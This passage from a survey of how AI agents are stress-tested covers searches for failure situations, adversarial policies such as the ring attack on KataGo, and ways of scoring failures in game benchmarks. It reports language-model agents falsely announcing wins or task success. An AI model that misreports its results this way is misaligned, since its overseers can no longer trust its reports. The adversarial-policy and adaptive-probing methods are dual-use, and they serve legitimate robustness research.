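| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

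In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Rerunning the situations in which the agent failed during training is easier and often works better than random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others. The predictor can suggest situations the agent has never encountered, but it assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in similar ways. If an agent learns a risky behavior late in training, its earlier versions may not reveal the resulting failures.

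*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how misleading old records can be. In a simulated parking task, 2.6% of the logged episodes were failures. When most of the logged situations were rerun with the finished agent, 71 failures became successes, 20 successes became failures, and the failure rate fell to 1.4%.

Earlier predictors of this kind learn only from the starting situation and the final outcome. Xu and colleagues also use everything in between. They train a model to imagine how an episode would unfold, including what the agent would do, and score each situation by

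Σ (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (probability that this ending is a failure)

averaged over several imagined episodes. If an episode has a 0.3 chance of ending early, with an 0.8 chance that this is a crash, and otherwise ends later with a 0.1 chance of a crash, the score is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

Each method could then run 50 tests in the real simulator. Xu and colleagues counted only new failures, because some searches start from known failures and could otherwise score well by repeating them.

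| New failures in 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best search with imagined episodes | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best search with an earlier kind of predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. How much a search helps also depends on how rare failures are. In the parking task, 50 random tests found an average of 0.5 failures, and the search found about 29 times as many. The driving agent failed in 12.8% of the situations that the researchers reran. At that rate, 50 random tests would find about six failures, roughly half as many as the best search found.

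### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search that looks for trouble makes an agent seem far worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ wₜcₜ, with wₜ = p(xₜ) ÷ q(xₜ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cₜ is 1 if test t failed and 0 if it did not. xₜ is the starting situation of test t, p(xₜ) is how often that situation occurs normally, and q(xₜ) is how often the search chooses it.

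For example, suppose 1% of roads are icy, and a car crashes on 10% of icy roads and never on dry ones. Its true crash rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random tests would produce one crash on average. If a search makes half of the 1,000 roads icy, about 50 tests will end in a crash. The raw rate is then 5%, which is 50 times too high. Weighting each icy road by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 corrects the estimate to 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%. This estimate also varies much less than one from random tests, because it is based on about 50 crashes instead of one.

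The correction works only if the search sometimes tests every kind of situation in which the agent can fail. If the car sometimes crashed on dry roads but the search tested only icy ones, no weighting could account for the dry-road crashes.

Always testing the most dangerous situation is the best way to find one failure, but a bad way to estimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from choosing situations in proportion to p(x) × √f(x), where p(x) is how often a situation occurs and f(x) is its chance of failure. If one of two equally common situations is 400 times as likely to cause failure, it gets only 20 times as many tests.

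"Rigorous Agent Evaluation: An Adversarial Approach to Uncover Catastrophic Failures" compared random testing with a search weighted toward likely failures. It measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. The weighted search needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The paper also tested whether each method could pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing could not rank the 36 versions that never failed during the test, while the weighted search chose a version that was over three times as robust.

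If the predictor badly underestimates the danger of some situations, the search will rarely test them, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Running random tests alongside the search gives some protection and at most doubles the amount of testing.

### A map of mistakes on a football pitch

A list of 50 failures is less useful if they are all versions of the same mistake. Quality-diversity search deals with this by dividing the possible situations into categories and keeping the worst failure it finds in each.

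Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built a search of this kind, called MADRID. They used it on TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. They divided the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and gave each cell 51 slots, one for each reference player they compared with TiZero. These were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in bots.

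MADRID takes a stored scenario, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and calculates TiZero's regret:

regret = V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. MADRID averages V over four repetitions and stores the new scenario if its slot is empty or holds a scenario with lower regret. For example, if the reference player scores in three of four attempts and TiZero, starting from the same positions, concedes once and never scores, the regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

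On randomly generated scenarios, average regret was slightly negative, so TiZero looked better than the reference players. But by the end of the search, the reference players scored against TiZero in about 70% of the stored scenarios. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It took shots from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position, and it rarely passed to a teammate with a better chance of scoring. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and an attacker could get past three of them at walking pace.

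Because MADRID compares TiZero with weaker players, every high-regret scenario comes with evidence that something better was possible. This filters out most of the unavoidable failures that are a problem for adaptive stress testing. But the comparison misses any mistake that every reference player also makes. MADRID also ignores how likely a scenario is, so some of the positions it finds may never come up in a match. Another approach keeps the starting positions unchanged and trains an opponent to beat the agent.

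*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to robot models that turn images and written instructions into movements.

### Language models that write the tests

Language models can also propose scenarios, but they tend to repeat themselves. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests language-model agents for harmful choices, found that scenarios written in a single pass were often shallow and fell into a few patterns, even with more randomness in the model's output. It therefore assembles each scenario from separate parts, such as the agent's role, its tools and a log of earlier events.

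Another remedy is to give the model the results of its earlier tests. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two small models to plan collisions in a driving simulator. A "student", GPT-5 nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives two other cars a speed and a position relative to the tested car for each of six ten-second periods. If the last ten results show too little progress, a "teacher", GPT-5 mini, suggests a new approach, such as using one car to block the tested car's escape while the other cuts in.

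On average, 90.8% of these scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for a genetic algorithm and 64.0% for a language model that received no feedback. The genetic algorithm found more collisions per simulated hour (179 versus 136), but its results varied much more between runs.

The teacher probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. At the car's normal speed, 92.6% of the scenarios written without its guidance caused a collision, compared with 90.8% of those written with it. Ghazal and colleagues point out that guided scenarios produced over 77% of all collisions, but at that speed they also made up 78% of all scenarios. The teacher is used only when the search is going poorly, so it may have prevented a larger decline. The experiment can't show whether it did, because it didn't include a full run without the teacher.

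The researchers also estimated how many collisions the tested car could have avoided, by checking whether it had room to swerve or stop during the last two seconds. It could have avoided 39.8% of them when its target speed was 60 miles per hour and 80.3% when the target was 48. At least part of that difference comes from the test itself, because the assumed stopping distance falls from about 57 metres to 37. Ghazal and colleagues describe the measure as weak evidence that a failure is worth fixing. They also did not assign probabilities to the other cars' behaviour, so a 90.8% collision rate mostly shows how effective the models are at producing collisions.

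A language model can also help after a test. *AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes that a model read the simulator's logs, suggest why a run failed, cite the exact moments in the log that support its explanation, and design follow-up tests.

Researchers now search for failures in language models in much the same way. *ProbeLLM* (2026) chooses each new question based on the answers so far, then groups wrong answers that seem to share a cause, since a single wrong answer may not point to a recurring weakness. *CART* (2026) found that an adaptive search usually produced a higher failure rate than replaying a fixed set of test cases. Models from DeepSeek, Google and Zhipu were especially sensitive to the adaptive search, while Claude held up comparatively well. The search tests some types of failure more than others, and the type with the highest rate was one of those it had tested less. *CART* therefore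 warns against using the share of tests devoted to a problem to estimate how common it is in the real world.

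## How do opponents expose weaknesses in strong agents?

MADRID found TiZero's mistakes by placing the players and the ball in arbitrary positions. An opponent in a real match can only create awkward positions through its own legal moves. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to do this to one particular agent, called the victim.

### Training against a frozen victim

Researchers freeze the victim's policy and then train a new agent against it. At the end of each game, the new agent gets a positive reward if the victim lost and a negative reward otherwise. It can make only the moves available to any player, so it cannot edit the victim's observations or add noise to them.

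Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the victim becomes part of the environment. If the adversary takes action a in state s, the probability that the game moves to state s′ is

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum covers every action b the victim can take, π(b | s) is the probability that the victim chooses b, and T describes the game. The adversary doesn't need to know π or T, since it can learn by playing.

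An opponent trained against a particular agent can learn which choices that agent favors. Suppose the victim walks from A1 to C3 on a nine-square grid, taking the clockwise route through A3 with probability p and the route through C1 otherwise. A guard blocks either A3 or C1 and wins if the victim comes that way. A guard that chooses at random wins half the time, regardless of p. A guard trained against this victim always blocks the more common route and wins with probability max(p, 1 − p). At p = 0.9 it wins 90% of games, even though the victim does as well as any other against random guards.

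A victim's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst possible opponent than a perfect player would. The perfect choice here is p = 0.5, which loses half the time, while a victim with p = 0.9 can lose 90% of the time, so its exploitability is 40 percentage points. In large games nobody can compute the worst opponent, but any trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability.

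Attacks differ in how much access to the victim they require. With black-box access, an attacker can play against the victim as often as they like and observe its actions. With gray-box access, they can also run the victim's neural network on any position they choose, which helps them predict its replies. Neither requires access to the network's weights. An attacker with no access to the victim can train against a similar program and hope the attack also works on the victim.

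### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used black-box access to attack simulated humanoid robots that play simple sports. The victims had learned by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

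To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

| Games won by the runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Runner cannot see its opponent | 22% | 99% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against a normal blocker but almost completely protected it against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it.

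A limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of these games, so training had produced something more specific than an unfamiliar posture. In the penalty shoot-out, however, those two opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so some victims there were vulnerable even without a targeted attack.

The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it can use to confuse its victim (15 values instead of 24). A four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could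 explain part of the difference.

Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play a normal blocker, and one that practised against both got somewhat worse at normal play. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. The new adversaries won by lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining had removed the original weakness.

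### The ring in Go

These humanoids played below human level, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", the number of positions it examines per move.

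Wang and colleagues used gray-box access to train an adversary against KataGo. KataGo normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense in self-play. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so they trained it first against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

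The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended while a few stray stones still cancelled KataGo's largest territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

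Researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and found a much more serious attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
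|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search clearly helps KataGo, but it is an impractical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

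The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. Finding the ring attack took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but people can copy the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two stones and extra time in a match against KataGo this year, to make the contest roughly equal.

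The attack also works on other programs. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves. Human players adjusted better and have used the ring to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring already on the board. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

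In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries to test later networks from this programme and each of two other defences. One of these defences alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The other replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

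| Defence | What the new adversary did | Its win rate | Victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Captured a ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Captured a ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
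| Nine rounds of retraining | Captured a long ring, leaving many of its own stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Captured a ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The practice positions stopped the original ring attack but not its variants. They also didn't stop the "gift" attack in the first row, which has no ring. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A few moves of search usually reveal the problem, so the attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

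Nine rounds of retraining gave KataGo a good defence against every adversary it had already played. The adversary in the fifth row was not used in those rounds and took less than 5% of KataGo's training compute to train, though it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually protect KataGo against new ones, if somebody finds a way to generate them with less compute.

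The transformer program also lost to large rings, which rules out a popular explanation for the flaw. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups by a local rule that breaks down on large rings. The transformer program learned only from its own games, so it could not have inherited the flaw from KataGo. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

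### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since changed its architecture. According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to transformers in late August. The site describes the new models as stronger and more efficient, but its update log does not mention ring attacks.

Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may help a network resist these attacks better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared such a network with a convolutional one. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings, 30 times each. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

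That is a large improvement, but the adversary had trained against KataGo and was not trained further during the test. Earlier defences did even better in this kind of test but failed once the adversary could train against them. It is unclear how a newly trained adversary would do against the mixed network or KataGo's current transformers.

### Why self-play misses the ring

In self-play, a program learns from the mistakes that its own copy punishes. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring of stones in Go as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the mistake goes unpunished. Some idealised forms of self-play would, in theory, avoid this problem by leading to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

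A KataGo developer gives a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments. Rings are rare in self-play, and they come in a huge number of variations, which differ in size, in how solidly they are connected, and in whether the group inside is living or dying. The network's training on ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to all of these. Each new adversary probably finds one or two gaps and keeps exploiting them, leaving many others undiscovered. This fits the table above, where five of the six attacks are versions of the ring.

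*Go has been un-solved* (2023) proposes that a simple method, passing counts of empty points from stone to stone, gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. The network would therefore gain little by learning a more complicated rule that also handles rings. The paper attributes the problem to both convolutional networks and scarce data, with a stated confidence of just over 70%. The transformer experiment is evidence against the role of convolutional networks, but not against the role of scarce data.

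A flaw that rarely matters in ordinary games has almost no effect on average results. If a ring of stones decided one ordinary game in 10,000, fixing the weakness would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But KataGo loses 97% of its games against an opponent that can build a ring in nearly every game.

KataGo's users could reasonably object that these positions never arise in ordinary play. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A flaw that rare hardly matters to a player who wants a practice partner. Adaptive stress testing also gives little weight to improbable failures, which is sensible when simulating pedestrians, because they don't study a car's software to find ways to make it fail.

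The objection that these positions are rare fails when an opponent who wants to win can learn the trick from published games. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the losses, since KataGo kept losing to new rings after its developers added rings to its training. The objection is weaker still for the gift attack, because its shape does occur in real games. KataGo's developer says the shape is usually harmless there, since the stones are played in a different order and the repetition rule doesn't apply. The network's predictions stay the same when that rule changes, so it appears to have learned that the shape is always safe.

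### Opponents that study language models

Language-model agents can be predictable too, and an opponent may not need millions of games to notice. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can work out another player's strategy by watching it. The targets were 75 programs that language models had written for five games, including poker, a snake game and a robot battle. In each of five rounds, the observing model watched the target play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing behaviour. It then submitted a program meant to copy the target.

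The researchers measured how far the copy's actions were from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with a simple starting program:

share of the distance closed = 1 − (distance of the best copy ÷ distance of the starting program)

GPT-5, the best of the 12 models, closed 72% of the gap between copy and target on average, while the weakest closed 34%. At 72%, a copy that started at a distance of 0.5 would end at 0.14. In the snake game, GPT-5 inferred that one target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

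A target's playing strength had little correlation (0.10) with how hard it was to reconstruct, though all 75 targets came from the top of their pools, so their strength varied less. The models then used the reconstructed code to write counter-strategies, which gave them a measurable advantage. This especially helped the weaker models, which otherwise struggled to find a good counter. But the targets were fixed programs, and a language model that chooses each move anew may be harder to reconstruct.

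In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), two language models played a small version of Liar's Poker with Solly, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Players in this game bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. The first model's bids closely matched its own hand, and the second model, which bid next, gained an advantage from this. The paper's intuition is that people who can adapt would easily beat such models, but it has no result showing this, and the models, such as OpenAI's o3, are old.

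In ordinary poker, it is harder to separate exploitation from a difference in skill. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands to a superhuman poker program, after correcting for luck. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a player who folded every hand in a two-player game would lose about 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.3 therefore played well below expert level, but an opponent that studied its habits might win more. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies some likely weaknesses to exploit: models rely on rules of thumb, get facts about the game wrong, and sometimes act against their own reasoning.

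*Game Arena* (2026) gives models unusually good conditions for studying each other. Ten models play one another at poker for 20,000 hands per pair, and each side plays the same cards in turn to reduce luck. Each model receives the full history of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent folded, and has instructions to depart from balanced play only to exploit the opponent. A model may still win just by being better at poker, so repeating the match without the history would show how much of its profit came from learning about its opponent.

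None of these experiments trained an adversary against a frozen frontier model for as long as KataGo's attackers were trained, perhaps because so many games against a large model would be expensive. Experiments with frozen victims also don't cover agents that keep learning from their games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent can use its moves alone to steer another's learning, either towards cooperation or towards being exploited. Its experiments used only one small model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the players could not talk to each other.

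## How are failures diagnosed and scored?

The rules of Go determine whether an adversary has beaten KataGo, but in most simulated worlds researchers have to decide what counts as success and how to check for it. When an agent fails, they also need to find out which mistake caused the failure and whether the agent would have done better with a different harness or on a second attempt.

### Did the agent win?

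Asking an agent whether it succeeded is the easiest check, but the answer is unreliable. In the AI Village project, seven language-model agents had five days to complete as many games as they could, each with its own computer for three hours a day. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, reports that they won none. Claude Opus 4.1 nevertheless announced a win at Mahjong Solitaire, where the player clears the board by matching pairs of tiles, although it had not matched any. Claude Opus 4 declared victory in Minesweeper and claimed that it had flagged all ten mines and that the counter stood at 000, when it had flagged four and the counter stood at 006.

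Agents can also be wrong about why they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them, concluding each time that the game was broken when it had actually misused the controls, such as by dragging a block when the cursor wasn't on it. These models date from 2025, but the newer GPT-5.4 also falsely declared success in about a third of its failures in household and street simulators.

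A human viewer can catch such claims and notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But seven agents playing for 15 hours each produce 105 hours of play to watch. A second language model could watch instead, though it may share the player's weaknesses. If Opus 4 misread the mine counter, a similar model given the same screenshot could misread it too.

Ouyang and colleagues avoided model judges in *GameWorld* because they consider them noisy. They used an engine-state check, which scores an episode from the game's internal variables. For each of their 34 browser games, they added code that exposes variables such as the score, level, coordinates and remaining lives. There are 233 variables in all, or about seven per game. After every action, the evaluator reads them and calculates

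progress = (best score so far − starting score) ÷ (target score − starting score)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the task is to collect ten coins, and the agent collects six, dies, restarts and collects three, its progress is 0.6 and the task counts as a failure.

| | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (best agent) | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 40.6% |
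| Person new to the games | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Person who had practised | 77.1% | 82.6% |

Each human figure comes from one student, so it is rough. The agents' progress is about twice their completion rate, which means they often got part of the way and then stalled.

An engine-state check gives the same result every time, but it tests only what its designer specified. For example, a final count of blocks in Andrzejewski's diamond task would miss any gold that the agent removed and later replaced. The check also needs access to the game's internals or a substitute for that access. *Mastering PokeGym* uses an automatic evaluator that recognises task-relevant states in a commercial 3D Pokémon game.

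### Credit for speed and short routes

Once several agents can finish a task, counting completions no longer separates them. *SpeedrunBench* had models play Pokémon Blue up to the first badge, which a player earns by beating a gym leader. Three models, all using the same harness, earned the badge.

| | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time | Multiple of the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
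| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

A completion score would give all three 100%.

Measuring how quickly agents finish a task can also reveal a weakness that is missed by checking only whether they finish. In the platform game SuperTux, agents could edit and replay a complete list of button presses up to 200 times. Agents that started from a recording that reached the goal in 9,498 frames improved on it by at most 12%. Without the recording, five of the six models found routes 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than their own edited versions of it. The slow recording apparently kept them from looking for a different route. The sixth model, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it had the recording.

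For navigation, the standard measure of efficiency is success weighted by path length:

score = S × L ÷ max(P, L)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the agent's route. If an agent succeeds in 25 steps when the shortest route takes 10, it scores 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. A failure scores 0 regardless of the route's length, so an agent gains nothing by giving up early.

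Researchers usually report success weighted by path length (SPL) as an average over many episodes, which can hide how an agent fails. An agent that always succeeds but travels 2.5 times the shortest distance averages 0.4, as does one that takes the shortest route when it succeeds but fails in 60% of episodes. Researchers therefore need to report the success rate alongside the score.

### Poor navigation or poor judgement?

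An agent that has to navigate and judge other players can lose because it is stuck behind a door or because it trusts the wrong player. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a game built to tell these failures apart. In the game, which resembles Among Us, "crewmates" walk through rooms on a grid and complete tasks while "impostors" try to kill them. The players periodically vote on whom to remove. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or removing all the impostors. There is no discussion, so players have to judge one another by what they have seen.

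Each crewmate normally has three tasks, which require 3, 8 and 13 repetitions of the same action while facing the right square. Shindo and colleagues measure three things:

- Task performance is Σwₖcₖ ÷ Σwₖ, where cₖ is 1 if the agent completed task k and wₖ is the task's weight.
- Planning success is Σrₖ ÷ (number of tasks), where rₖ is 1 if the agent reached task k and faced it at least once.
- Planning performance is the shortest possible number of steps divided by the actual number, averaged over the tasks that the agent completed.

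An agent that reaches two of three equally weighted tasks but completes only one has a planning success of 0.67 and a task performance of 0.33. The scores differ because the agent reached one task but failed to carry it out.

The efficiency measure is flawed because it counts the actual steps for every task from the start of the episode, so the time spent on one task also counts against the next. Suppose three tasks are all 10 steps from the start and from one another, and an agent does them in the best order without a wasted move. It completes them after 13, 31 and 54 steps, while the fewest steps each would take on its own from the start are 13, 18 and 23. Its efficiencies are therefore 1, 0.58 and 0.43, for an average of 0.67. The measure also ignores unfinished tasks, so an agent that goes straight to one task and never finishes the others scores a perfect 1.

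*SocialGrid* also detects loops and stalls automatically:

| Failure | What triggers the detector |
|---|---|
| Door toggling | Opening or closing the same door 3 or more times within 10 steps |
| Door spam | 5 or more door actions within 15 steps without moving |
| Position ping-pong | Visiting 3 or fewer squares at least 4 times within 20 steps |
| Backtracking | Going forward then backward, or left then right, at least 3 times within 15 steps |
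| Oscillation | Alternating single steps in opposite directions at least 4 times within 10 steps |
| Turning on the spot | 4 or more turns within 8 steps without moving |
| Idling | 5 or more "do nothing" actions in a row |
| Task fixation | 10 or more task actions in a row without completing a task |

Rules like these are transparent and take little compute, but their thresholds need care. The longest task takes 13 actions, so the last detector, as the paper describes it, would flag an agent doing that task correctly. Counting only actions that fail to advance the task would fix this. Detectors also identify behaviour without explaining it. The agent that shuttles between A1 and A2 to collect a reappearing token would trigger the ping-pong detector, although it is maximising its reward.

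Shindo and colleagues added a planning oracle to separate navigation from judgement. The oracle is a conventional program that finds the shortest path and puts the best next action into the agent's prompt, but the agent still chooses its own action. If navigation was the problem, the agent should improve with the oracle, and any failure to identify impostors should remain.

| | Without the oracle | With the oracle |
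|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by GPT-OSS-120B | About 50% | 100% |
| Planning performance, most models | 0.2 or less | Below 0.5 |
| Steps flagged as failures, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Steps flagged as failures, Phi-4 Reasoning | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Votes that correctly name an impostor | About 33% | About 33% |

All but the last row come from games without impostors. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, was the only one to complete every task with the oracle. Without the oracle, it missed half its tasks, although the detectors flagged only 1.4% of its steps. Most of its wasted effort therefore took forms the detectors don't cover, such as long detours.

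The oracle did not help the agents spot impostors. With two impostors among seven players, a crewmate who votes at random among the other six is right 33% of the time. Voting accuracy also stayed near 33% as the number of rooms in the building rose from 4 to 16, while task and planning scores fell from 0.46 to 0.30.

The paper gives two different averages for voting accuracy in a league where each model played against the others with the oracle on, 29.9% and 40.2%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even 40.2% would not be impressive, because a random vote is right 40% of the time after one crewmate dies and 50% after two.

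The agents' trust ratings were no better. Each crewmate rated how likely every other player was to be innocent, and Shindo and colleagues scored the ratings by their average squared error. Against impostors played by GPT-OSS-120B, most models scored about 0.33, which is what random ratings would give. They would have done better by rating every player at 0.5, indicating complete uncertainty, which would give an error of 0.25.

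The voting figures measure judgement directly, so they are more useful than the results of whole games. Even with the oracle, those results aren't a clean test of judgement, because the oracle also guides impostors to their victims. Impostors won about 93% of league games.

Shindo and colleagues tested only open models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores on foot and indoors in GTAGym suggest that the best closed models would need the oracle much less. It is unknown whether these models would be better at finding impostors.

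### Finding the decisive error

A long run usually contains many mistakes, most of them harmless. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have let the agent succeed, and it may come well before any visible trouble. HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？* describes Claude Opus 4.5 circling a Pokémon gym for four days because it did not realise that one of its Pokémon had to cut down a tree. A loop detector would have flagged the circling, but after stopping the loop, the agent still would not have known to cut down the tree.

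The cause of a failure can predate the run. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 spent nearly the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Binksmith attributes this partly to old to-do items that o3 had not removed from its memory when it was given a new goal.

Researchers can test where a run went wrong if the simulator can save its state. Suppose an agent fails a run of 1,000 steps, and researchers restart it 20 times from each of several saves. It succeeds in 16 attempts from the start, 15 from step 500 and one from step 750, so the decisive error probably lies between steps 500 and 750. Repeatedly halving that interval would narrow the error down to a single step in about eight rounds, or about 160 partial runs.

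Rerunning the agent from earlier saves doesn't show where a run became hopeless if the agent makes the same mistake every time, because it then loses from every save. A stronger player, such as a person or a program like the *SocialGrid* oracle, has to take over instead. The run became hopeless just after the latest save from which that player can still win.

Reading the log takes less work, but language models have been poor at it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 teams of language-model agents, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automatic method picked the labelled agent in 53.5% of cases and the labelled step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. A random guess would find the right step in a 50-step log 2% of the time, so 14.2% may be well above chance.

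The models Zhang and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are old, and current models may do considerably better. Labeling the first error that matters, as in GTAGym, is an easier task. But a first error is not always decisive, since Astra recovered from about two-thirds of its first errors.

Researchers should check that an agent's actions reached the game before attributing a failure to its planning. In *GameWorld*, 8.3% of the actions that GLM-4.6V proposed were invalid. Most of these were replies without a usable command, often because the model had reasoned for so long that its output was cut off. For most of the other models, less than 0.1% of actions were invalid.

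### The same model in another harness

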